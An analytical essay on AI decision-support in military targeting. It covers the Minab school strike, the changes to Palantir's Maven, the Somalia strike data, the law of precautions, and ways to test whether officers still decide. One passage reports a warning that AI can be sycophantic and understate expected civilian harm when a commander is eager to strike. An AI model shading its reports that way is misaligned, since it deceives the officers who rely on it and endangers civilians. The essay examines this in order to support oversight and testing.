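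AI may also make this mistake. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Claude Marked an Iranian School as a Military Target* (2026) reports on a simulation by Vals, a company that evaluates AI models, in which Claude Opus 5.5 classified a primary school in Iran as a military target in 69% to 72% of the trials. The simulation did not use Maven, and a model's answer depends heavily on the information and instructions it receives. Even so, an army should not assume that a recent model will recognise a school that its analysts have missed.

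### The changes to Maven

After the strike, Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to the system. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, which relays Bloomberg's reporting from September 2026, describes software that can reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag anomalies and inconsistencies, and help analysts tell whether a building is military or civilian. Staff now use more open-source information about civilian activity near targets. Central Command has tightened its procedures for reviewing targets before a strike.

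The additional information may be the most useful change. The school's website and the playground were visible to outsiders, so a search of public sources could have contradicted the database. In the numerical model, too, a new source of information helped more than an improved interface.

Palantir says that the new functions can identify "factors that would disqualify a target", which describes a caution-only prompt. A function that helps analysts judge what a building is used for is not caution-only, because its answer can also be "military". If the software has missed evidence that the building is a school, that answer could reassure an officer who might otherwise have looked again. It is unclear from the published descriptions whether users see a verdict, the evidence behind it or both. This matters because an officer can check a dated photograph of a playground but not a bare "no anomaly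 found".

The new functions also address only part of what went wrong. *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran*, published by the Asser Institute, a Dutch centre for international law, argues that such systems could already flag the age of data and prompt further verification. CNN's sources likewise describe alerts that existed before the war. If commanders bypassed those alerts to save time, they could bypass the new ones too. The tighter review procedures may matter more than the software, particularly if someone has to record a reason for overriding a flag.

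Maven also cannot correct the military's authoritative intelligence databases on its own. If it flags a school and an analyst removes the building from tomorrow's target list, the database still describes the building as a Revolutionary Guard facility. Another planner may retrieve the same entry next month, perhaps through different software or at a different headquarters. Each time the entry is retrieved, protecting the school depends on another flag and another correct response.

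The risk from a wrong entry can grow quickly when it keeps coming up for review. In the numerical example, the reviewer and the software together stopped 82% of wrong targets when the prompts worked as intended. If the same wrong entry came up for five independent reviews, each with an 82% chance of stopping it, the probability that all five would stop it is only 37%. Real reviews are not independent. An analyst may remember the building, which would improve the odds, or the software may miss the same clue every time, which would make them worse. Correcting the entry once would remove the danger from every later list.

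Letting the software make that correction alone would be risky, because it could wrongly delete a real weapons store, or an enemy could plant false evidence of a school. It would be safer to send every flag to a named analyst at the agency that owns the database and block the target until the analyst answers. The 2019 observation about Minab was right, but it failed because the correction stayed in a separate system. A flag that stays inside Maven could fail in the same way.

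Nobody has published measured results for the changes. Useful figures would include how many targets the software has flagged, how many of those flags were right and how often commanders overrode them. According to The Yeshiva World, some defence officials and outside experts still worry that incorrect intelligence could lead to deadly mistakes.

### Somalia before and after Maven

An earlier use of Maven allows a rough before-and-after comparison. In December 2017 the US military introduced Maven's image-recognition software at an airbase in Somalia, where American forces were fighting the armed group Al-Shabaab. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an analysis for Airwars and The Intercept, compares reported American strikes in the two years before and the two years after that date. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) gives the counts. The last two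 rows of the table are calculated from them.

| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Share of strikes with reported civilian casualties | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Deaths expected at the earlier rate per strike | 25 | 60 |

Most of the increase in civilian deaths came from the larger number of strikes. If each strike had killed as many civilians on average as before, the 153 strikes would have killed about 60, so the rise in deaths per strike accounts for about 19 of the 54 additional deaths. Maven might be partly responsible for the increase in strikes, since finding more targets was one of its purposes.

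The rise in the rate is weaker evidence. The shares in the table correspond to about nine strikes with civilian casualties before Maven and at least 31 after. By a standard calculation, the rise in the rate could easily be due to chance. A few strikes with many victims could also change the number of deaths per strike considerably. These are minimum counts of alleged American strikes, so better local reporting could make harm appear to rise even if it had not.

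Other changes happened at about the same time. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Donald Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". The government loosened rules that had required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed in strikes there. It also let lower-level commanders approve strikes, and private contractors took on a larger role. Any of these changes could have increased both the number of strikes and the harm from each one, even with perfect software.

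Shabibi acknowledges that other factors contributed to the deaths and does not claim to have shown that Maven caused them. The analysis concludes only that there is no evidence from Somalia that the software reduced harm. That is a fair reading, although the data do not rule out a small benefit that looser rules outweighed. Comparing strikes that used Maven with strikes that did not, all from after the rules changed, would be more informative, but outsiders cannot do this because the Pentagon seldom discloses which strikes used AI.

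The early software was also much less capable than today's. Its first models detected objects with less than 30% accuracy in unfamiliar terrain and uncertain conditions, and sometimes less than 10%, according to a book by journalist Katrina Manson cited in Bot Mutiny. They may have done better in Somalia, because the developers had first trained them on thousands of hours of drone video from there.

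A strike in Syria in 2019 shows that correct detection can also contribute to harm. During the raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. It killed two men and severely injured a third, Barakat, who later told NPR that they were farm labourers on their way home from an olive press. The US military rejected his claim of civilian harm and never released the results of a second review. If Barakat's account is true, the software correctly detected the vehicle, but the people who received that information misjudged who was inside. A higher detection rate would have brought more vehicles to the commander's attention but would not have corrected that mistake.

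### The case that these tools protect civilians

Military leaders and contractors argue that better information leads to better decisions. Two weeks into the war in Iran, Cooper said AI tools help leaders "cut through the noise" and decide faster than the enemy can react. A Palantir spokesperson told Airwars and The Intercept that Maven's technology is critical to deterrence and to "the protection of civilians" in war. These are general claims from people with a stake in the system, but sound arguments support them.

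At Minab, a human analyst noticed the school in 2019 and then lost track of the correction. Software could compare every planned target with new satellite images each week and search for public references to each address. Fatigue would not affect it after fifty valid targets, and it could cover thousands of low-priority sites that no analyst has time to revisit. Commanders could choose to use the time Maven saves on routine planning to check doubtful targets. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that forces currently use these systems mainly to produce as many high-value targets as possible.

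Larry Lewis, whose research for CNA proposed several of the warnings described earlier, also thinks the choice of purpose is decisive. In his experience, civilian harm often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and AI that simply copies existing tasks can speed up such errors. He told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for features that prevent civilian harm, "so they don't get them". The changes made after more than 150 people died in Minab are an exception.

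Albergotti compares the debate with the one over self-driving cars, which cause some horrific accidents but have far fewer fatal ones than human drivers. Researchers can compare the crashes of self-driving cars and human drivers over the same number of miles, but no armed force publishes the figures needed to compare wrongful strikes on targets that AI helped to select with those on similar targets that people selected without it.

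It is hard to compare targeting with and without AI in the Iran war, because Maven supported the American campaign from its first day. Earlier wars had different enemies, rules and weapons, so a difference in civilian deaths could have many causes. Even a comparison within one war could mislead if staff used AI for urgent targets and older methods for well-documented ones, since urgent targets would probably involve more errors with either method.

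The public record is also a poor sample of what the software does. Minab became known because a school full of children was destroyed on the first day of a war, and Airwars could find relatives and teachers who named the dead. Journalists may never learn of a mistaken strike on an isolated farmhouse. Successful warnings are even less visible, because a target that staff remove from a list leaves no damage to investigate. The blue outlines on Maven's map may have prevented many attacks on schools and hospitals, or almost none, and only people with access to the system's records could find out.

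## Whether the human still decides

Even if those records showed that Maven had halved the number of wrongful strikes, that alone would not show whether officers were examining each target more carefully or approving whatever the software proposed, which would be displacement.

Defence officials tend to answer this concern by saying who is responsible. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, one official says that the operator and their superiors, not the software, are responsible for using AI lawfully. That identifies who is responsible for a mistake, but it doesn't show that the operator had enough time and information to decide.

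### What the law requires before an attack

The main rules are in Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The United States has not ratified the treaty, but Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, thinks the duty to verify targets is likely also customary law, which binds states without a treaty.

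Under Article 57, people who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. They must also weigh the expected civilian harm against the military advantage, and refrain from attacking if the harm would be excessive. If it becomes apparent that the target is civilian or that the harm would be excessive, the attackers must cancel or suspend the attack. For example, a crew sent to strike a warehouse must stop if it realises the building is now a clinic, even if the commander approved the strike an hour ago.

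Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* (2026) explains that "feasible" means practicable or possible in the circumstances. What is feasible therefore depends on the available time, information and equipment. A commander with two days must do more than one with two minutes. New software can also raise the standard, because once a force can compare old and new satellite images in seconds, it is harder to argue that the comparison wasn't feasible.

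These duties apply to planners as well as to the officer who gives final approval. Wolf divides AI-assisted targeting into stages, including deciding what kinds of people or objects are lawful targets, choosing how to classify them, and classifying each one. The person who sets the score above which software labels someone a fighter may affect thousands of people, while the approving officer considers one name at a time. Investigators who examined only the officer's approval could miss the more consequential decision.

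No formula determines when civilian harm is excessive. The ICRC's commentary on the protocol gives commanders a "fairly broad margin of judgement", and lawyers assess their decisions by what a reasonable commander, competent and acting in good faith, would have concluded from the information reasonably available at the time. This standard protects an officer who relied on a recent, well-supported report that later proved wrong, but not one who avoided learning the facts. Woodcock and Dorsey (2026), in *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law*, stress that what a commander should have known matters as well as what the commander knew.

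They also worry that the standard could drift. If every force approves targets in a minute, that may start to look reasonable. That could happen, but the standard could also become stricter, since a commander who turns off warnings about old images may look unreasonable once those warnings are routine.

### Why the Pentagon's autonomy rule does not cover advice

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Kelley Sayler of the Congressional Research Service, cited in *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), explains that a person can exercise this judgment without manual control, by assessing an area and deciding to deploy a weapon that then operates by itself. Such a weapon normally needs approval from three senior officials before formal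 development and another three-person approval before use, but the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review when there is an urgent military need.

Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out in *AI Decision Support Systems* that the directive covers fully and semi-autonomous weapons but not software that analyses intelligence or recommends targets. They attribute the lack of scrutiny to a flawed presumption that such software preserves human judgement because it doesn't fire weapons. The directive therefore requires two rounds of senior review for a missile that selects its own target, but none for a program that proposes a thousand buildings to a tired officer. The law of war still applies to the resulting strikes. Congress has also ordered the Pentagon to assess its major AI systems, but the deadline is January 2028.

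The official quoted by NOTUS also said the directive maintains that a human operator has always been "in the loop" when forces use autonomous capabilities. Sayler's reading does not support a claim that strong, and the directive is the wrong document to cite for software that gives advice.

Congress has considered closing the gap. The House Armed Services Committee's version of the 2027 defence bill would direct the Pentagon to extend the directive to mission planning. One analyst quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* called this a "big change". According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the Senate committee's version would require systems to keep records of the data and logic behind target selection. It would also set up a repository for failures and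 near misses, which could supply some of the missing evidence about errors that people catch in time.

Other governments use similar phrases. An article on The Cove, an Australian Army website, compares Britain's "appropriate human oversight" with NATO's "appropriate levels of judgment and care". An observer could not tell from these phrases alone whether an officer who pressed "approve" had exercised any judgement.

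### Whether numbers narrow legal judgement

Jessica Dorsey, a legal scholar at Utrecht University, and others argue that software can narrow a commander's judgement before the commander begins to exercise that judgement. An estimate such as "expected civilian deaths: 4" leaves out harm that is harder to count, like the loss of a district's only clinic. It can also become an anchor, a starting figure from which people adjust too little when they learn something new.

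American forces used to limit how many expected civilian deaths a commander could accept without asking a superior. The limits were supposed to send difficult cases up the chain of command, not to define what was lawful. Critics feared that a commander with a limit of ten would come to regard nine deaths as acceptable. The Pentagon had dropped these limits from its doctrine by 2018.

Woodcock and Dorsey add that people remain in the process but increasingly approve outputs instead of questioning the intelligence behind them. A slow step may give somebody time to doubt, even though designers may see it as a delay to remove.

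Supporters reply that better information improves legal judgement. According to an article in *JUSTICE*, the journal of the International Association of Jewish Lawyers and Jurists, AI helps commanders cover more sources in real time. *Designing Lawful Military AI* (Assaad and Dorsey, 2025) reports that proponents expect more accurate operations and better compliance with the law. Investigators can also compare a written estimate with what later happened, which they can't do with a commander's private guess. Vestner argues in *The Law of Targeting's Mechanisation and Objectivisation* that AI makes targeting law both more mechanical and more objective, so both sides may be describing the same change.

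Shereshevsky objects that legal scholars often assume deference to machines without evidence and overlook algorithm aversion. The experiments with cadets and soldiers support this objection, although many of those participants could check the advice with their own eyes. Dorsey's concern does not depend entirely on deference, because an officer who distrusts the figure of four deaths may still argue about whether it should be three or five and never ask about the clinic.

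A prompt such as "Expected deaths: 4. Permitted: 15" comes close to settling the legal question of whether the expected harm is excessive, whereas "This image is four years old" provides a fact and leaves that question open. Software could estimate the harm, giving a range and a list of what the estimate omits, but a commander should decide whether the harm is excessive.

### Whether a commander may ignore a warning

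Supporters of prompts can also argue that a commander who ignores an available warning has breached the duty of care. A report to the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia on NATO's 1999 bombing campaign, cited by Völkerrechtsblog, said that commanders must ensure that available technical means are used to identify targets properly. If software warns that the only image of a warehouse is four years old, and a new one would take ten minutes to obtain, skipping the check before a planned strike is difficult to defend.

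But a duty to consider a warning is different from a duty to obey it. In the numerical example, about six warnings in seven were false, so an officer who obeyed them all would reject 98 valid targets. Fear of prosecution could have the same effect if officers thought overriding a warning would count against them whatever their reasons. A better rule would require them to consider each warning and, if they override it, briefly record why.

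Commanders would also have to examine the warning system. Völkerrechtsblog argues that having a human decide does not satisfy the duty to verify if opaque or insufficiently validated software has shaped the information they use. The absence of an alert would likewise be a poor defence if nobody had established which errors the software could detect.

*JUSTICE* acknowledges the objection that rapid target suggestions may leave too little time for feasible precautions, but replies that Israeli procedures include several steps to confirm that each target is military. Those steps answer the objection only if staff have time to carry them out properly. Andersin (2025) concludes that commanders need a better technical understanding of these systems and must take enough time to verify the targets the systems generate.

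### Options instead of a recommendation

*Artificial Intelligence in Military Decision-Making* (French and Lindsay, 2022) proposes that AI generate options for people to choose from, never just one, because a single option becomes "the voice of authority". The AI could also supply facts and reminders without recommending a decision.

French and Lindsay use the killings at Haditha, Iraq, in 2005 as an example. US Marines killed 24 unarmed civilians there after a bomb killed a marine. Researchers who studied one minute of the incident concluded that the marines had missed visual cues, including that a civilian car was riding too high to be full of weapons and explosives. French and Lindsay imagine software that displays the message, "Apparent civilian car detected. Not carrying a heavy load."

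They also suggest that software could ask questions. In variations of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, an authority told participants to give another person what they believed were electric shocks. Participants became more willing to resist when a peer or second authority questioned the orders. A machine might have a similar effect, but soldiers could dismiss a machine more easily than a person standing beside them.

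French and Lindsay's diagnosis is less reliable for the Vincennes disaster. They attribute it to automation bias, but the crew, not Aegis, misidentified the airliner.

A list of options can also steer people. Software might offer a commander three ways to bomb a warehouse without offering the option to wait. The commander may not know which alternatives the software discarded or why it listed one option first. Developing several plans also takes time, and a 2023 US Army handbook allows a commander who has extremely little time to have staff develop only one.

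Even the reminders may not be neutral. One of French and Lindsay's examples combines "Likely civilians detected" with a statement that the rules prohibit firing unless fired upon and that there is no incoming fire. This could be an excellent prompt, but it amounts to an instruction not to shoot.

French and Lindsay also worry about ethical deskilling, in which people who seldom make hard moral decisions get worse at making them. They compare this with the US Navy's return to teaching navigation by the stars, partly so that officers would notice when electronic navigation failed. An option generator would leave the final choice to the officer but take over thinking up alternatives, which is also a skill. Officers could keep practising that skill by writing down their own options before they see the software's. At a minimum, every menu should include the options of not striking and of gathering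 more evidence.

### When every target is lawful

Shereshevsky and Yuval Shany, a law professor at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, raise a concern that would remain even if the software never made a mistake. The law of war does not require a force to attack every lawful target. Forces often hold back for moral or practical reasons, or because they cannot find and attack everything. If software removes that last limit, destruction can increase greatly without any single strike breaking the law.

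Shereshevsky compares a human-led process that finds 100 legitimate targets in a year with an AI system that finds 50 a day, or more than 18,000 a year. A commander might consider each target properly even though nobody had decided that the war should involve 18,000 strikes.

One reply is that a determined state would cause widespread destruction anyway. Shereshevsky accepts that this is an open question, particularly for urban wars between bitter enemies, and describes the argument as theoretical. Another reply is that striking lawful targets faster could shorten a war. A longer list could also let a commander choose the targets furthest from civilians, but only if commanders select from the list. One of Abraham's sources said that officers in Gaza faced pressure to find more targets when the list ran short.

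Shany and Shereshevsky suggest several remedies. One is a rule that would presume an AI-assisted strike illegal if expected civilian harm exceeded a fixed threshold, or would allow such strikes only against high-value targets. Shereshevsky acknowledges that "high value" is hard to define and that the rule could encourage defenders to place their forces among civilians.

Dorsey's concern about numbers also applies to a fixed threshold. Commanders could treat the new limit as an allowance, as critics feared they had treated the old American limits. The threshold might still be worthwhile if it prevented more harm than it normalised, but a force would have to check whether expected deaths began to cluster just below it.

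Warnings about mistaken targets do nothing about this problem, because the targets are real. A prompt aimed at restraint would need a different question, such as "What would this strike achieve that the forty approved today will not?" It should go to the commander who controls the whole campaign, since an officer reviewing one building may not be able to answer it.

### When a nudge respects the officer's judgement

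Every screen puts something first and makes some actions easier than others, so designers always steer people to some extent. They can still make the steering easy to notice and resist. The table compares two invented designs for the warehouse.

| | Caution beside the approval button | List of targets with "approve" already ticked |
|---|---|---|
| Is the influence visible? | Yes, the message states its concern | Barely, because the ticks look like routine formatting |
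| What does refusal cost? | One sentence explaining why the strike should go ahead | A separate form for each target removed |
| Does it give reasons? | The address and a dated photograph | A score of 91 |
| Who chose the default? | The commander, in written guidance | The contractor, in the factory settings |

The first design leaves the officer's judgement largely intact. The second formally allows the officer to refuse everything, but an officer in a hurry may approve targets without making a real decision.

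A prompt can also be ineffective if officers dismiss it out of habit, which they may do when it takes only one click. Before the Minab strike, senior commanders reportedly bypassed correct alerts to save time. Requiring a written reason or a second signature makes refusal harder but may make officers think. The added effort seems fair if it applies to going ahead with a doubtful strike and officers can meet the requirement quickly when they have a good reason.

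A common objection to nudges, that governments shouldn't steer people for their own good, is weaker here because the officer is deciding whether other people will die, and those people have no say in how the prompts are designed. Armies already restrict their officers through orders and law. The greater danger is that hidden steering makes it unclear who decided. If officers approve a target because it was already ticked, whoever chose that setting shares in the decision, and an investigation should be able to identify them.

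An AI system can also influence an officer in ways nobody chose. Rosen and Anderson-Samways warn that AI can be sycophantic, telling users what they want to hear. It might play down expected civilian harm when an accurate figure would complicate the mission. An officer cannot resist this influence without a way to notice it, so a force would have to test whether the system's answers about the same target change when the commander is eager to strike rather than doubtful.

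### Caution compared with a recommendation to strike

A false caution usually does less harm than a false recommendation to strike. The law also supports treating the two differently, because a commander may usually decline to attack a lawful target but may never attack a civilian one. A caution also leaves more for the officer to do, since somebody has to make the check and interpret the result.

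The campaigners Guyot and Moyes (2026), in *AI-based targeting in armed conflict*, call on states to stop using AI systems as a basis for target recommendations until international rules exist. Their proposal covers systems that generate, identify or recommend targets, so it does not clearly rule out software that only prompts people to reconsider targets they have chosen. The distinction could be hard to maintain, because software that can recognise a clinic can often recognise a rocket launcher too. A force could switch from one use to the other with a software update.

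The main objection to caution-only prompts is that caution can also be a mistake, as it was on the Stark. A stream of messages that always points towards waiting could make officers hesitate while their own soldiers are under fire, even if the messages are called "information".

Suppose troops under fire request 100 air strikes, and software advises a further check on ten of them. Two of the ten are aimed at the wrong target, and the checks prevent both. If each of the ten delays carries a 10% chance that a soldier dies, one soldier will die on average for every two wrongful strikes prevented. These figures are invented, and the comparison also depends on how many civilians each strike would have killed. Commanders should decide openly how much risk soldiers should accept to protect civilians. That is a moral judgement, and software designers should not settle it by choosing a warning threshold.

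The objection is strongest for urgent defence and weakest for a planned strike on a warehouse, where a delay rarely endangers anyone. A force could therefore require a pause before planned strikes but show only brief status updates to crews supporting troops under fire. It could also display facts that favour acting, such as "two soldiers wounded, firing continues", as long as the software did not turn them into advice to attack.

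Prompts that only urge caution can also displace the human decision-maker. Officers may cancel every strike the software flags, which in effect gives it a veto, or they may treat the absence of a flag as a recommendation and approve every other strike. The veto is less troubling than a machine that selects people to kill, but a force should test whether its officers do either.

### How to test for displacement

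The override rate, the share of recommendations that officers reject, is the easiest figure to collect, but it is misleading. Suppose software recommends 1,000 strikes, 20 of them on wrong targets. The table shows three hypothetical officers.

| Officer | Override rate | Wrong targets rejected | Valid targets rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks the evidence | 2.8% | 18 of 20 | 10 of 980 |
| Approves everything | 0% | 0 of 20 | 0 of 980 |
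| Rejects one in ten at random | 10% | 2 of 20 | 98 of 980 |

The third officer looks the most independent but exercises no judgement. The first looks almost as compliant as the second but prevents 18 wrongful strikes. If the force made the override rate a performance measure, officers could meet it by rejecting a few unimportant targets each week. A high override rate for cautions can also be sensible if most of the cautions are false.

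A better test would measure how often officers reject wrong advice and how often they reject right advice. In exercises, trainers could plant errors, such as a recommendation to strike a former weapons store that is now a clinic. If officers are still deciding, they should reject wrong recommendations much more often than right ones. The health workers in Kano rejected most advice but barely distinguished good advice from bad. The planted errors should be rare and varied, because officers who expect one in every exercise will check more carefully than they do in real operations.

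Recording an officer's judgement before the software's advice appears would show whether the officer had formed one and how often the advice changed it. But people can become attached to an answer they have written down. To avoid this, a force could give the same folders to two randomly chosen groups of officers and show the advice to only one. If the groups reach different decisions, the advice has had an effect, and the planted errors would show whether it was good.

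An officer can be influenced by a recommendation and still be the one deciding, since a sensible officer gives weight to a reliable adviser. A more demanding test would change the evidence while keeping the recommendation the same. Some officers would see "strike" beside an ordinary photograph of the warehouse, and others would see it beside a photograph of patients at the warehouse door. If both groups approved the strike equally often, the officers would be following the recommendation and ignoring the evidence.

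The time officers spend on a target can reveal a problem but cannot prove that they are thinking, since a tired officer may stare at a screen for five minutes. A quick decision can also be sound, as when an expert correctly rejects an obvious mistake in seconds. Comparing the time spent on easy and doubtful targets is more informative, because an officer who takes 20 seconds over both is probably not examining the doubtful ones.

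Arithmetic can also show when proper review is impossible. Woodcock and Dorsey cite a Pentagon ambition to generate up to 1,000 targets an hour. At that rate, a single reviewer would have 3.6 seconds per target, and giving each target 20 minutes would require more than 330 reviewers working at once. Gary Corn, a former legal adviser to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told CNN that the issue is how fast one chooses to "run with scissors".

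Officers should also be able to explain a decision without looking at the recommendation. An examiner could ask what evidence showed that the target had a military use and what would have changed the officer's mind. Citing the system's score would be a bad answer. People are good at inventing reasons afterwards, so the examiner should compare the explanation with a log of the files the officer opened before approving the strike.

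An officer who cannot safely refuse a recommendation is not really deciding. A force should check whether people who reject recommendations receive worse evaluations, lose assignments or have to do extra paperwork. Anonymous surveys could help, because few officers will tell a superior that they are afraid to say no. The force should also check whether officers who delay after a warning face the same consequences, since an officer who expects punishment for any delay may override a warning they believe is correct.

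Rosen and Anderson-Samways recommend naming one accountable person for each engagement that involves AI-generated targets, requiring careful human review of each target at every stage, and keeping auditable logs. Logs would make most of these tests possible. But naming an accountable person only settles in advance who will be blamed, unless that person has the time to examine the target and the authority to refuse it.
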